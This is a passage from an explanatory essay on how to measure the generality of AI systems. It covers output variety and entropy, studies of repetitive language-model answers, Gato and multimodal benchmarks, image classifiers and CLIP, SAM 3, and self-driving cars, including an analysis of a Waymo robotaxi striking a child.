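People also call a model "multimodal" because of the inputs it accepts. LLaVA, for example, accepts images but produces only text. The talk *On Path to Multimodal Generalist* (Fei, 2025) separates models that only take in images, video or audio from models that also generate them, and many well-known models are in the first group. Counting inputs together with outputs would overstate the variety of what these models produce.

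### Counting possible outputs

If a system can produce *N* different outputs, each output carries at most log₂ *N* bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary might contain 50,000 of them.

| Output | Number of possibilities | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 image labels | 1,000 | about 10 bits |
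| One of 361 points on a Go board | 361 | about 8.5 bits |
| 100 tokens of text | 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰ | about 1,560 bits |

By this measure, a short paragraph has more than 150 times the capacity of an image label. But nearly all of the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible sequences are gibberish, and many of the rest differ only in wording. A program that picks tokens at random has the same maximum capacity as the best language model. A weather program that prints a temperature to six decimal places has a million times as many possible outputs as one that rounds to whole degrees. The extra digits add about 20 bits of capacity but don't make the forecast more useful for everyday decisions.

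The result also depends on what counts as one output. If all 100 moves a Go program makes in a game count as one output, that output contains up to 850 bits, more than half the figure for the paragraph, although the program only plays Go. The number of possible outputs therefore measures the size of the output format, which can be very large even when the system can do little with it.

### Measuring the variety of actual outputs

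Entropy takes account of how often each output occurs. If output *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

and the effective number of outputs is 2 raised to the power H. The effective number is easier to interpret, because a system with an effective number of 3 has as much variety as one that produces three outputs equally often. A classifier that uses all 1,000 labels equally often has an effective number of 1,000. If it answers "cat" 90 percent of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999 labels, the effective number falls to about 2.8.

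A tester can calculate entropy over all of a system's outputs or only over its outputs for one prompt. Information theory connects the two:

H(output) = I(prompt; output) + H(output | prompt)

The first term on the right is the information the outputs carry about the prompts, and the second is the average entropy that remains when the prompt is fixed. The second term is zero for a classifier that always gives the same picture the same label, and the first is zero for a program that picks tokens at random.

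Performing different tasks mainly requires the first kind, because a system has to respond differently to different requests. But this term doesn't measure usefulness either. A program that repeats its input would score very highly on it, so a tester still has to check whether each output is good.

### How similar language models' answers are

The best-known recent study of output variety, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), examines variation under a fixed prompt. It collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots, such as requests for a metaphor or a slogan. It put 100 of these questions to more than 70 language models and discusses 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each question 50 times, giving 125,000 answers for the 25 models.

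To compare answers, Jiang and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction as vectors and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. For 79 percent of model-question pairs, the average similarity among the model's own answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases in their descriptions of a line of iPhone cases.

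Random pairs of answers to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but this is too low a baseline for judging a score of 0.8, because answers to the same question share a topic and usually a style, whatever ideas they contain. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured how similar such answers are when their ideas differ, using answers from Jiang and colleagues' own models. They compared pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated questions suggests.

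Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated the effective number of comparisons in newer models' metaphors about time. They asked 15 models for a metaphor 50 times each and had a language model record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers, but the effective number was 6.23, mainly because 132 answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86. How varied the models look therefore depends largely on how one counts answers that list several metaphors.

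Responses about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried. Neither study has a usable human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they might give much the same answer. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but suspected that language models had written most of the replies.

Variety can also change with the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers spread over many more dimensions of the embedding space. Among answers that could be classified, the share of the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the gain in variety may therefore be in wording more than in ideas.

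These findings matter for creative work, but they are weak evidence about generality. A model that always compares time to a river may still translate, write code and summarize contracts. Repetition limits a model only on tasks that require many different answers. Brainstorming is one such task, and it appears in about 15 percent of the open-ended questions that Jiang and colleagues collected.

### Text as a universal format

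A count of output modalities is hard to interpret because text can encode many other kinds of output. "Nf3" is a chess move, a few lines of code can draw a chart, and a written command can move a robot. A model that produces only text counts as having one modality, even if other programs turn its text into chess moves, charts and robot movements.

Si, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to control simulated robots. The model looks at camera images and writes short Python programs that call ready-made operations, such as moving an arm, closing a gripper or finding an object's position. The programs can check a result and try again without another call to the model. GPT-6 Astra completed 71.7 percent of 700 simulated task instances by writing programs, compared with 63.1 percent when it requested the same operations through separate tool calls.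 The instances it solved both ways took an average of 8.7 model calls with programs and 17.0 with separate tool calls.

GPT-6 Astra produced only text in these experiments, while the whole system produced physical movement, at least in simulation. The number of output modalities therefore depends on whether one counts the outputs of the model alone or of the whole system. Some of the ready-made operations were trained models that turn images and instructions into motion, so part of the skill lay outside GPT-6 Astra.

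Crediting a text model with every form of output that text can encode would make almost every language model count as fully general in output, including those whose chess moves are illegal and whose programs crash. Si and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on a set of task instances it had not been trained on. It completed 18.8 percent of them at first, and 44.1 percent after practice at writing robot programs for 45 other instances. The form of its output was the same before and after, so only a test of its performance on tasks could reveal the difference.

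### Gato and its successors

Earlier researchers tried to build one network that could produce several forms of output. The best-known example is DeepMind's Gato, a network with 1.2 billion parameters. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained it to hold a conversation, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm.

Like a language model, Gato predicts one token after another, but some of its tokens stand for actions. Reed and colleagues split text into word pieces using a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0. They rounded each continuous quantity, such as the turning force at a robot's joint, to one of 1,024 levels, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023. Button presses use numbers below 1,024, so the same number can stand for a piece of text or a button press, depending on the context. Once Gato has produced enough tokens for a complete action, software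 converts them back into a button press or a set of forces.

Gato also receives images as input, but Reed and colleagues did not train it to predict them, so it can't generate images. It produces two kinds of output, text and actions, or three if button presses and joint forces count separately.

Gato controls its robot arm by setting four movement values and the state of the gripper 20 times a second. At up to 10 bits per value, a 20-second attempt at stacking blocks could carry about 20,000 bits, compared with about 1,500 for 100 of Gato's text tokens. But the arm's only task is to put a red block on a blue one, which is another reason not to treat output capacity as breadth.

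Gato's performance was uneven across its 604 tasks. Reed and colleagues scored it on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the level of a specialist system trained for that task. It scored above 50 on more than 450 tasks. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, whereas a similar network trained only on Atari beat human scores in 44. Gato learned nearly all of its skills by imitating recordings of specialist systems, so these results show breadth across tasks chosen in advance more than an ability to handle new ones.

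Gato also shows how a count of tasks can hide a gap in outputs. Its training data cover 596 control tasks, 254 of them in a single 3D navigation environment, and eight collections of text or of text with images. A version of Gato that couldn't produce text would lose only those eight collections and keep almost 99 percent of its tasks, but a count of output modalities would show that text was missing.

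Gato's closest successors are vision-language-action models, which take in images and instructions and produce robot movements directly. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested these and general-purpose models on perception, reasoning and control, and found that they were still far from general. Even GPT-5 had trouble with cooperative games, questions about 3D space and calling software functions during a conversation. Newer models are considerably stronger and may no longer fail at these tasks.

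A large language model that writes code can outperform systems built to move robots. Si and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark designed for trained robot policies, and gave it only simple geometric operations that they had written themselves. It succeeded 51.6 percent of the time, against 32.2 percent for the best of the 33 entries on the public leaderboard. It also did 2.3 times as well writing code as it did controlling the robot's hand directly. Evidently, a system that produces movement natively doesn't always accomplish more than one that writes programs to produce it. But those programs rely on other software to carry out the motion, and a call to a large model is too slow to direct an arm 20 times a second, as Gato does.

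### A benchmark for understanding and generation

*On Path to Multimodal Generalist* (Fei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called General-Bench and a five-level scale called General-Level, and uses them to score more than 100 multimodal models. General-Bench has 702 tasks and about 325,900 examples, covering 145 skills and five major modalities. It separates comprehension tasks, such as answering a question about a video, from generation tasks, such as making a video.

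General-Level is meant to reward what Fei and colleagues call synergy, where learning one task or modality improves performance on another.

| Level | Basis of the score | What it is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best specialist's result on its own task | No generality |
| 2 | Average over comprehension and generation tasks | Breadth without transfer |
| 3 | Only results that beat the best specialist | Transfer between tasks |
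| 4 | Harmonic mean of the comprehension and generation scores | Transfer between understanding and producing |
| 5 | Results on language tasks that beat the best language specialists | Transfer from other modalities back to language |

A harmonic mean penalizes imbalance, so a model that understands pictures, sound and video but produces only text descriptions of them would score poorly at level 4. That is appropriate for a measure of output variety.

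Showing transfer directly would require training one version of a model on task A, another on task B and a third on both, then comparing them. This is impractical for models already trained on everything together, as Fei and colleagues explain on the project's web page, *Does higher performance across tasks indicate a stronger capability of MLLM* (multimodal large language model). They instead assume that a general model that beats the best specialist at a task must have drawn on what it learned elsewhere.

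This assumption is questionable because a general model might win simply by being larger or by having been trained on more examples of the task. The method could also miss transfer. If learning about video raised a model's score on images from 40 to 60, but the best image specialist scored 70, the model would get no credit. And a bundle of separate models, each slightly better than the previous best specialist, would appear to have a lot of synergy even though the models had learned nothing from one another. Fei acknowledges that the method simplifies synergy and needs improvement.

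Requiring a model to beat specialists also mixes generality with capability. A model that was mediocre at all 702 tasks would score at level 2 but not at level 3. Specialists are also hard to beat because developers tune them on each task's training data, which they don't do for the general models.

No model reached level 5. Few beat the specialists at all, and most were better at comprehension than at generation. Most supported only one modality besides language, while a few, such as NExT-GPT-1.5 and Unified-IO-2, supported all of them. The signs of synergy were strongest between images and video. Language seemed to help with other modalities, but those modalities did little to improve language. The models date from before mid-2025, so their rankings are old. The test also has far more image tasks than audio or 3D tasks, so its averages favor models that specialize in images.

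### Generality for a particular user

*Your Prompt Is My Command* (Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure of multimodal models called "human-centred generality", which depends on the user. A system is general for a given person to the extent that it is effective on the tasks that matter to them, with the prompts they tend to write.

On this view, an extra form of output has no fixed value. Adding speech to a chatbot may do nothing for a lawyer who drafts contracts, but it could greatly widen what the chatbot can do for someone who is blind. Two people could get different results from the same image generator because one writes better descriptions. This view describes usefulness more realistically than a count of modalities does, but it gives a different answer for every user. Anyone who wanted a single figure for the system would have to choose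 a population of users and weight their tasks, much as Dhar and colleagues weight tasks by how likely they are to come up.

### What outputs add to a count of tasks

Other schemes don't measure output separately. The OECD's 2022 framework puts "Task & Output" in one dimension and describes a typical output as part of a task, such as a label for recognition. This makes sense because a task usually specifies the form of its result. If someone asks for a drawing of a floor plan, for example, a written description of the rooms would not satisfy the request.

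In Google DeepMind's taxonomy, Burnell and colleagues call the ability to produce outputs "generation." They place the ability to come up with many distinct ideas under cognitive flexibility, one of the executive functions. This separates the kinds of output a system can produce from the variety of its ideas. A system that speaks, writes and moves could be strong in generation and still give the same metaphor to everyone who asks for one.

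If a list of tasks already includes drawing, speaking and moving objects, counting the forms of output separately adds no information about what a system can do. But real lists are rarely that complete, and most of their tasks may share one form of output. Suppose a test has 90 tasks that require text, five that require images and five that require speech. A system that passes only the text tasks scores 90, while one that passes 60 text tasks and all the others scores 70, even though it produces three forms of output instead of one.

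| | Text-only system | Mixed system |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks passed | 90 of 90 | 60 of 90 |
| Image tasks passed | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Speech tasks passed | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Share of all tasks | 90% | 70% |
| Average of the three forms | 33% | 89% |

The text-only system seems broader if every task has equal weight, and the mixed system seems much broader if every form of output has equal weight. Neither weighting is obviously right, and the second gives five speech tasks as much influence as 90 text tasks. Publishing results for each form separately avoids the choice and shows where each system fails.

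A count of modalities is also useful before any testing, because a system that can't produce speech, even with the help of other software, will fail every task that requires it. The count can therefore rule out large groups of tasks with little effort, and lawmakers have used output tests for similar reasons. But the count can't show that a system performs the remaining tasks, since a model that can produce speech may still be unable to hold a useful conversation.

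## Image classifiers

The way a fixed-label image classifier works explains why it is narrow in its tasks, abilities and outputs. Its input is a picture, which the computer stores as a grid of numbers. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A neural network condenses these into a shorter list of numbers called features, which vary with patterns in the picture such as fur, wheels or feathers. The last layer of the network then computes one score for each label:

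score of label *k* = *w*ₖ · *x* + *b*ₖ

Here *x* is the list of features, and *w*ₖ and *b*ₖ are numbers that the network learned for label *k* during training. The program turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and returns the most probable label.

The classifier performs one task, choosing the label that best fits a picture, because the picture is its only input and users have no way to request a different task. The only ability it needs is visual recognition. It doesn't need language, since engineers attached names like "cat" to positions in its output list, and the network would work equally well if they had used numbers.

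An image classifier always outputs an item from its list of labels, even when none fits. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* that ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled pictures, has no label for seagulls. A classifier trained on ImageNet must therefore label a seagull as something else, perhaps an albatross.

### One task or a thousand

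The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 labels and 1.28 million training pictures. Sorting pictures by these labels is one task if the goal is to pick the label that fits best, 1,000 tasks if each label is a separate yes-or-no question, and 499,500 if telling apart each pair of labels is a task. One network does all of it after a single training run, which favors counting one task. But telling a beagle from a foxhound takes different knowledge than telling a viaduct from a pier, and only the second is useful to a bridge inspector, which favors counting them separately.

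The number of labels in a dataset is a poor measure of how many kinds of object it covers. ImageNet, for example, has separate labels for "notebook computer" and "laptop". Kisel and colleagues had people relabel 31,250 pictures from 625 of the ImageNet classes and found that 38 percent had more than one valid label and 4 percent had none.

Whether a mistake counts against generality or against capability can also depend on how finely one divides the task. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave InternVL3, a model that accepts pictures and text, multiple-choice questions about photographs of birds. It scored 99.8 percent at telling birds from other classes of animal, such as insects. It scored 90.8 percent at telling apart genera, such as albatrosses and gulls, and 61.2 percent at telling apart species within a genus, such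 as the black-footed and the Laysan albatross.

If a tester treated each level of bird recognition as a separate task with a pass mark of 80 percent, the classifier would pass two tasks and fail one, which is a gap in breadth. Another tester might treat bird recognition as one task that gets harder. The same results would then form a success curve that falls at the hard end, as expected from an even system of limited capability.

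### Accuracy on new pictures

Testers score classifiers on pictures that were not in the training set. A high score can look like evidence of generality, because the classifier succeeds on something new. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* explains why it isn't, by distinguishing levels of generalization:

- **Local generalization** is handling new cases of a known kind, within one task or a fixed set of tasks, after training on many examples. Chollet's example is a classifier that tells cats from dogs in pictures it has not seen before.
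- **Broad generalization** is handling a wide category of related tasks without further human help, including situations that the developers could not have foreseen. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would qualify.
- **Extreme generalization** is handling entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet's only examples were humans and possibly other intelligent species.

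A cat-and-dog classifier that correctly labels 99 percent of new pictures can't recognize a horse or detect whether a dog is asleep. Testing it on new pictures varies the input but leaves the task unchanged, so the score measures capability at that task.

Results on corrected ImageNet labels suggest that this success can be specific to the dataset. EVA-02, a specialized classifier trained on ImageNet, scored about 90 percent under both the original and the corrected labels. But Kisel and colleagues also tested it on 1,894 pictures that had a single correct label, different from the original one. EVA-02 labelled only 26.8 percent of these correctly, a lower share than four of the five multimodal models they tested. It had probably learned ImageNet's labelling habits, including the mistakes, along with what the objects look like.

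### Retraining for new labels

An engineer can reuse a trained network by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a score for each new label, then training it on labelled examples. This process, called fine-tuning, may also adjust the earlier layers. It usually takes far fewer pictures than training from scratch, because many of the features the network has already learned are still useful.

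The new classifier is as narrow as the old one. If a developer makes 50 classifiers from one network, the network has contributed to 50 tasks, but each classifier performs only one. The developer also has to choose the labels, collect the pictures and run the training each time. Chollet distinguishes generalization to situations new to the system from generalization to situations new to both the system and its developer. None of the 50 tasks meets the second, stricter standard, because the developer prepared the network for each one.

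A network's features can support tasks that the complete model does badly. Yu and colleagues trained a simple last layer on the features that LLaVA, a multimodal model, computes for remote-sensing images, which show objects from above. This layer classified 94.8 percent of the images correctly. When LLaVA itself answered multiple-choice questions about such images, it scored 60.3 percent. The features distinguished the objects, but the model often failed to connect them to the right names. LLaVA would count as able to do this task under a definition that includes whatever a system can "be adapted to" do, but might not if the model were tested as delivered.

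### CLIP and labels chosen at the time of use

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a network that can classify images into new categories without a new last layer. A user only has to supply their names. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, describes standard vision models as good at only one task and hard to adapt to another.

CLIP has two networks, one for pictures and one for text. OpenAI trained them together on captioned pictures, so that a picture and its own caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a picture, the user writes labels, such as "a photo of a zebra" and "a photo of a horse". CLIP turns each label into a list of numbers and selects the one whose list has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. In effect, the text network produces the last layer of a new classifier each time someone writes a list of labels.

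OpenAI tested CLIP on more than 30 existing data sets without training it on them. The tasks included reading text in pictures, recognizing actions in videos, working out where a photograph was taken and distinguishing closely related kinds of object. CLIP had some success on most of them and was often competitive with a model trained for the task. On ImageNet it matched the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures. Later models of this type are better. In tests by Kisel and colleagues, the best version of SigLIP 2 scored 84.1 percent on the original ImageNet labels, compared with 90.1 percent for EVA-02.

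CLIP is much broader in its tasks than a fixed-label classifier, because users can define new tasks after training. It is slightly broader in ability, because it has to relate words to pictures. Its output takes the same form, a choice from a list, so if the list contains only "cat" and "dog", it will choose one of them for a picture of a horse. The number of tasks a tester finds depends on how they are counted, because the many questions people can put to CLIP may all be one kind of problem, matching a picture to a description.

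### Models that classify and explain

A current multimodal model accepts a picture and almost any question about it. Given a photograph of a bridge, it can name the type, explain which parts identify it and estimate how many cars are on the bridge. Classification is now one of many tasks the model can do, and it uses language and reasoning as well as vision. If it answers only in text, however, it still scores 1 on a count of output modalities.

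These models are often less accurate than specialized classifiers at the specialists' own task:

| Pictures | Multimodal model | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original labels | 76.4% (GPT-4o) | 90.1% (EVA-02) |
| ImageNet, corrected labels | 82.4% (GPT-4o) | 90.0% (EVA-02) |
| Dishes of food | 95.3% | 98.6% |
| Types of aircraft | 66.2% | 95.4% |
| Banana diseases | 42.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 92.2% (BananaVLM) |

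The ImageNet figures come from Kisel and colleagues. Correcting the labels nearly halves the gap, and models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may have narrowed it further. The food and aircraft figures come from Yu and colleagues, who fine-tuned the multimodal models on the same kinds of pictures. The last row comes from *BananaVLM* (2026), whose specialized model is also a multimodal model, fine-tuned on about 800 labelled pictures.

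Letting a model answer in any words can lower its accuracy. Kisel and colleagues gave models all 1,000 ImageNet labels and told them to choose one. GPT-4o gave an answer that wasn't on the list for 5.3 percent of the pictures, and LLaVA-OneVision did so for 26.8 percent. A fixed-label classifier can't make this mistake. Replacing each of these answers with the listed label closest in meaning raised GPT-4o's score by one percentage point.

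The question format affects scores even more. On a sample of 625 pictures, GPT-4o scored 99.6 percent when choosing between the original label and three random ones, but 74.7 percent when choosing from the full list. A multiple-choice test with easy alternatives can therefore make a general model look as good as a specialist.

Specialized classifiers lose their advantage when they have few examples to learn from. *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026) compares a multimodal model with small classifiers adapted from a few pictures. On four sets of closely related categories, the multimodal model classified 80 to 100 percent of objects correctly, and the small classifiers 24 to 73 percent. The multimodal model had probably learned about these categories in its original training, since it recognized 99.7 percent of cars when given only the category names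 and no example pictures. On microscope images of cells, its accuracy with only the names was close to chance. It also took 1.0 to 3.3 seconds per query, at least 150 times as long as one of the small classifiers, which took 6.4 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

A model that names an object correctly may still explain its answer badly, so testers should grade naming and explaining as separate tasks. When Yu and colleagues asked InternVL3 about the features of birds, it was right about eye color 84.6 percent of the time but about tail shape only 10.4 percent. A model could easily name a species correctly and cite the wrong tail shape as a reason.

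Some multimodal models can also generate pictures, but not necessarily well. Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of one such model, BAGEL. The classifier recognized the type of aircraft in 53.7 percent of real photographs, but in only 13.3 percent of the pictures BAGEL generated from the names of the types.

The newest models can do many visual tasks that a fixed-label classifier can't attempt. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested them on 24 kinds of visual problem, including counting points, completing jigsaws and working out how a shape folds. GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6 percent of the problems in the main set and 80.6 percent in a second set that differed systematically from it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 71.3 percent and 48.7 percent. None of these models had trained on the benchmark, so their lower scores on the second set may only mean that it is harder. The results are still better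 evidence of breadth than any ImageNet score, because the benchmark varies the task as well as the image.

### Segmentation on request

Segmentation means marking which pixels of a picture belong to an object. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's segmentation model of the same name. A user can type a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", draw a box around an example or click on an object. For a phrase, the model returns a mask outlining each matching object, and in a video it keeps track of which object is which. One part of the model estimates whether the thing is in the picture at all, and another estimates whether each candidate region matches. The model multiplies the two results for each region's final score.

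Carion and colleagues tested SAM 3 on a benchmark with 207,000 different phrases. Their measure combines how well the masks fit with how reliably a model detects that an object is absent. On the part of the benchmark that three people had labelled independently, SAM 3 scored 54.1 and people scored an estimated 72.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can do a much wider range of tasks than SAM 3, scored 13.0.

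The masks have many uses. Meta's announcement of the latest version, *SAM 3.1* (2026), mentions video effects, previews of furniture in a buyer's room, and wildlife and ocean monitoring. SAM 3 can also count objects, and scored 93.8 percent on one counting test, compared with 92.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The form of output is essentially the same in all of these uses.

The 2026 update to SAM 3 tracks up to 16 objects in one pass and doubles the speed on videos with a medium number of objects. This improves performance without making the system more general. SAM 3 still can't handle a request such as "the second to last book from the right on the top shelf", and it has trouble with specialist terms such as "platelet" without fine-tuning.

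A multimodal model can make up for some of this by turning a complex request into short phrases, passing them to SAM 3 and checking the masks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and SAM 3 together scored 74.0 on a test of requests that require reasoning, compared with 61.3 for the best earlier system. The added breadth comes mainly from Gemini, so a tester should credit it to the pair rather than to SAM 3 alone.

### Components used in many sectors

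One objection to calling these systems narrow is that a component used in hospitals, factories and phones should be called general-purpose. People describe electric motors that way, although a motor only turns a shaft. Meta's vision models are similarly used across different fields. Meta's *Reimagining Independence* describes their use in assistive robotics at the University of Pittsburgh, and Meta also reports their use in scientific projects at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

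The usual reply is that the users supply the variety, while the program itself only assigns labels to pictures. The hospital provides scans with diagnoses, the factory provides pictures of faulty welds, and the phone maker writes the software that uses the labels to search a photo album.

This reply is convincing for a fixed-label classifier, because every new set of labels requires new examples and more training. It is weaker for systems that need less from their users. BananaVLM needed about 800 labelled pictures, but CLIP needs only a list of names, SAM 3 a phrase, and a multimodal model a question. A chatbot's users also supply all its requests, and nobody concludes from this that the chatbot is narrow. Generality depends on whether a system can take on a new task as delivered or only after someone has retrained it or built more software around it.

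By that standard, SAM 3 is general within segmentation, at least for everyday objects, and the number of sectors that use it does not change this. But because it is widely used, one fault in SAM 3 could affect a furniture shop, a wildlife survey and a robotics laboratory at once. This is a good reason to test shared components carefully, whatever their legal status.

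## Self-driving cars

The three measures differ more clearly for a self-driving car than for an image classifier. The car performs what most people would call one task, driving. This task requires many abilities, but the car's outputs are just a few control signals for the steering, accelerator and brakes. The car therefore looks narrow in tasks and outputs but broad in abilities. All three ratings can change depending on what a tester counts as one task, ability or output.

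### What counts as driving

SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, maintains the usual definitions for driving automation in its standard J3016. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), calls the moment-to-moment work of driving the "dynamic driving task". This task consists of steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. It excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel, as SAE International (2016) specified in an earlier edition.

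The standard pairs this task with an operational design domain, the conditions that developers built a feature to handle. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes it as when and where a feature should work. The conditions might be mapped city streets, daylight, no snow and speeds below a certain limit.

J3016 also has six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. At Level 4, it does the entire driving task and handles its own failures, but only within its operational design domain. Level 5 has no such limit. The levels describe how a person and a machine divide the work, so they don't measure breadth. A Level 4 shuttle that follows one mile of road on a campus ranks above a Level 2 system that can steer through hundreds of cities under supervision.

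### A child between stopped cars

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the last of five cars queueing at a stop sign and hurried across the road between her car and a large SUV in front of it. The robotaxi was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

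A driving system has to do four things in such a situation, and each uses different abilities.

The system first has to pick out a small moving shape at the edge of the SUV, recognize it as a child and work out how far away she is, which takes vision and spatial ability. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge.

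The system then has to predict where she will be a second later, which requires some model of how people behave. An adult who sees a car will usually stop, but a child hurrying to school may not. Prediction can also start before anyone is visible. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, mentions other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby, which would lead a careful driver to expect a child to appear.

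Planning means choosing whether to brake, swerve or do both, given the queue of cars on one side and the curb on the other. It takes reasoning and some knowledge of physics and traffic law. Control, the last step, is a motor skill that turns the plan into brake pressure and a steering angle.

Waymo reports that the car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This is good evidence of fast perception and braking, but weaker evidence of good prediction. With equally hard braking over the same distance, the car would have stopped in time from any speed below about 15.9 mph (the square root of 17² − 6²). A 15 mph zone had ended 40 feet earlier. The rough calculation suggests that slightly more caution before the girl appeared could have prevented the collision.

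A human Waymo agent in Michigan did the rest of the job, calling 911 and later sending the car directions for moving to the curb. Calling for help isn't part of the dynamic driving task, but people would expect a human taxi driver to do it.

### Separate modules and single networks

Early self-driving systems used separate programs for most of these steps. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the example of one model that detected pedestrians, another that tracked cars and a third that detected when a light turned green. Engineers can test such modules one at a time, but each module passes on only the information its designers thought the next one would need. If the perception module outputs only "pedestrian, 12 meters ahead", the planner cannot take into account that the pedestrian is looking at a phone.

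An end-to-end system uses one network trained to turn sensor data directly into driving. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems, and that Tesla's relies on cameras alone.

Waymo combines the two approaches. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "foundation model" with three main parts. A fast network merges data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and radar. A slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. A third part uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car. Engineers can train all three together, but the model also produces explicit lists of objects and lanes, and a separate safety layer checks each proposed path. Waymo uses large versions of the model to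 train smaller ones that can run in a car.

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* emphasizes that Waymo, Tesla and Wayve all now train their models end to end. Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet its safety standard. Axios considers the debate unsettled and notes that Waymo's recommended standards also favor a company with its head start.

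If ability generality means the number of abilities a task requires, a self-driving system's design doesn't affect how general it is. Responding to the child, the SUV and the curb requires the same abilities from any driver, so both kinds of system count as broad.

If generality means having abilities that can be used on other tasks, a self-driving system built as a chain of modules is narrow. Its pedestrian detector can't find a pair of scissors in a drawer, and its lane-change planner can't schedule deliveries. Its vision and planning work only for roads. Joining the modules into one network leaves the system just as limited, because the network has been trained only on traffic and can output only paths for a car.

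The Gemini-trained component is a harder case, because Gemini could already describe pictures and answer questions before Waymo adapted it to driving. But adapting a model to one job can weaken its other skills, and the smaller version in the car has to keep only the skills needed for driving. To test whether the system can predict people's movements outside driving, a tester could show it a video of a playground and ask which child is about to run for the ball.

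### Evidence of transfer

The best-documented kind of transfer is to new places. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that the British company drove one model in 90 cities on three continents in 90 days, without retraining it. Wayve had no earlier data for 14 percent of the cities and only sparse data from carmakers and other companies for 47 percent. Business Chief's *What Wayve’s $8.6B Valuation Tells Automotive Leaders* puts the total for 2025 at more than 500 cities, 219 of them without earlier local data.

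People supervised these drives, and the figures give the number of cities visited but not how often a supervisor had to take over. The drives show that the model could cope with unfamiliar roads, but not that it could do so without supervision. Local data can still help a good deal. After Wayve expanded from Britain to the United States in 2024, its model needed 500 hours of American data to approach its British performance, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

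Driving skill can also transfer to another vehicle. Waabi (2026) reports that a system trained on a Peterbilt truck drove a Volvo truck with different sensors and controls on highways and city streets, without new training data. The company gives no mileage or error rates. In both cases the inputs or the vehicle changed but the task was still driving, so neither is evidence that the system could do anything else.

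Waymo's research model EMMA provides evidence of transfer between tasks. In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) adapted a small version of Gemini to plan a path, detect objects in three dimensions and map the lanes ahead. They compared a model trained on all three tasks with models trained on one task each. Joint training improved object detection by 5.5 percent and lane mapping by 2.4 percent, well beyond the variation between runs. Planning improved by 1.4 percent, but the standard deviation was 2.8 points, so that gain could be due to chance. This comparison tests transfer directly, while General-Level only approximates such a test by comparing models with specialists.

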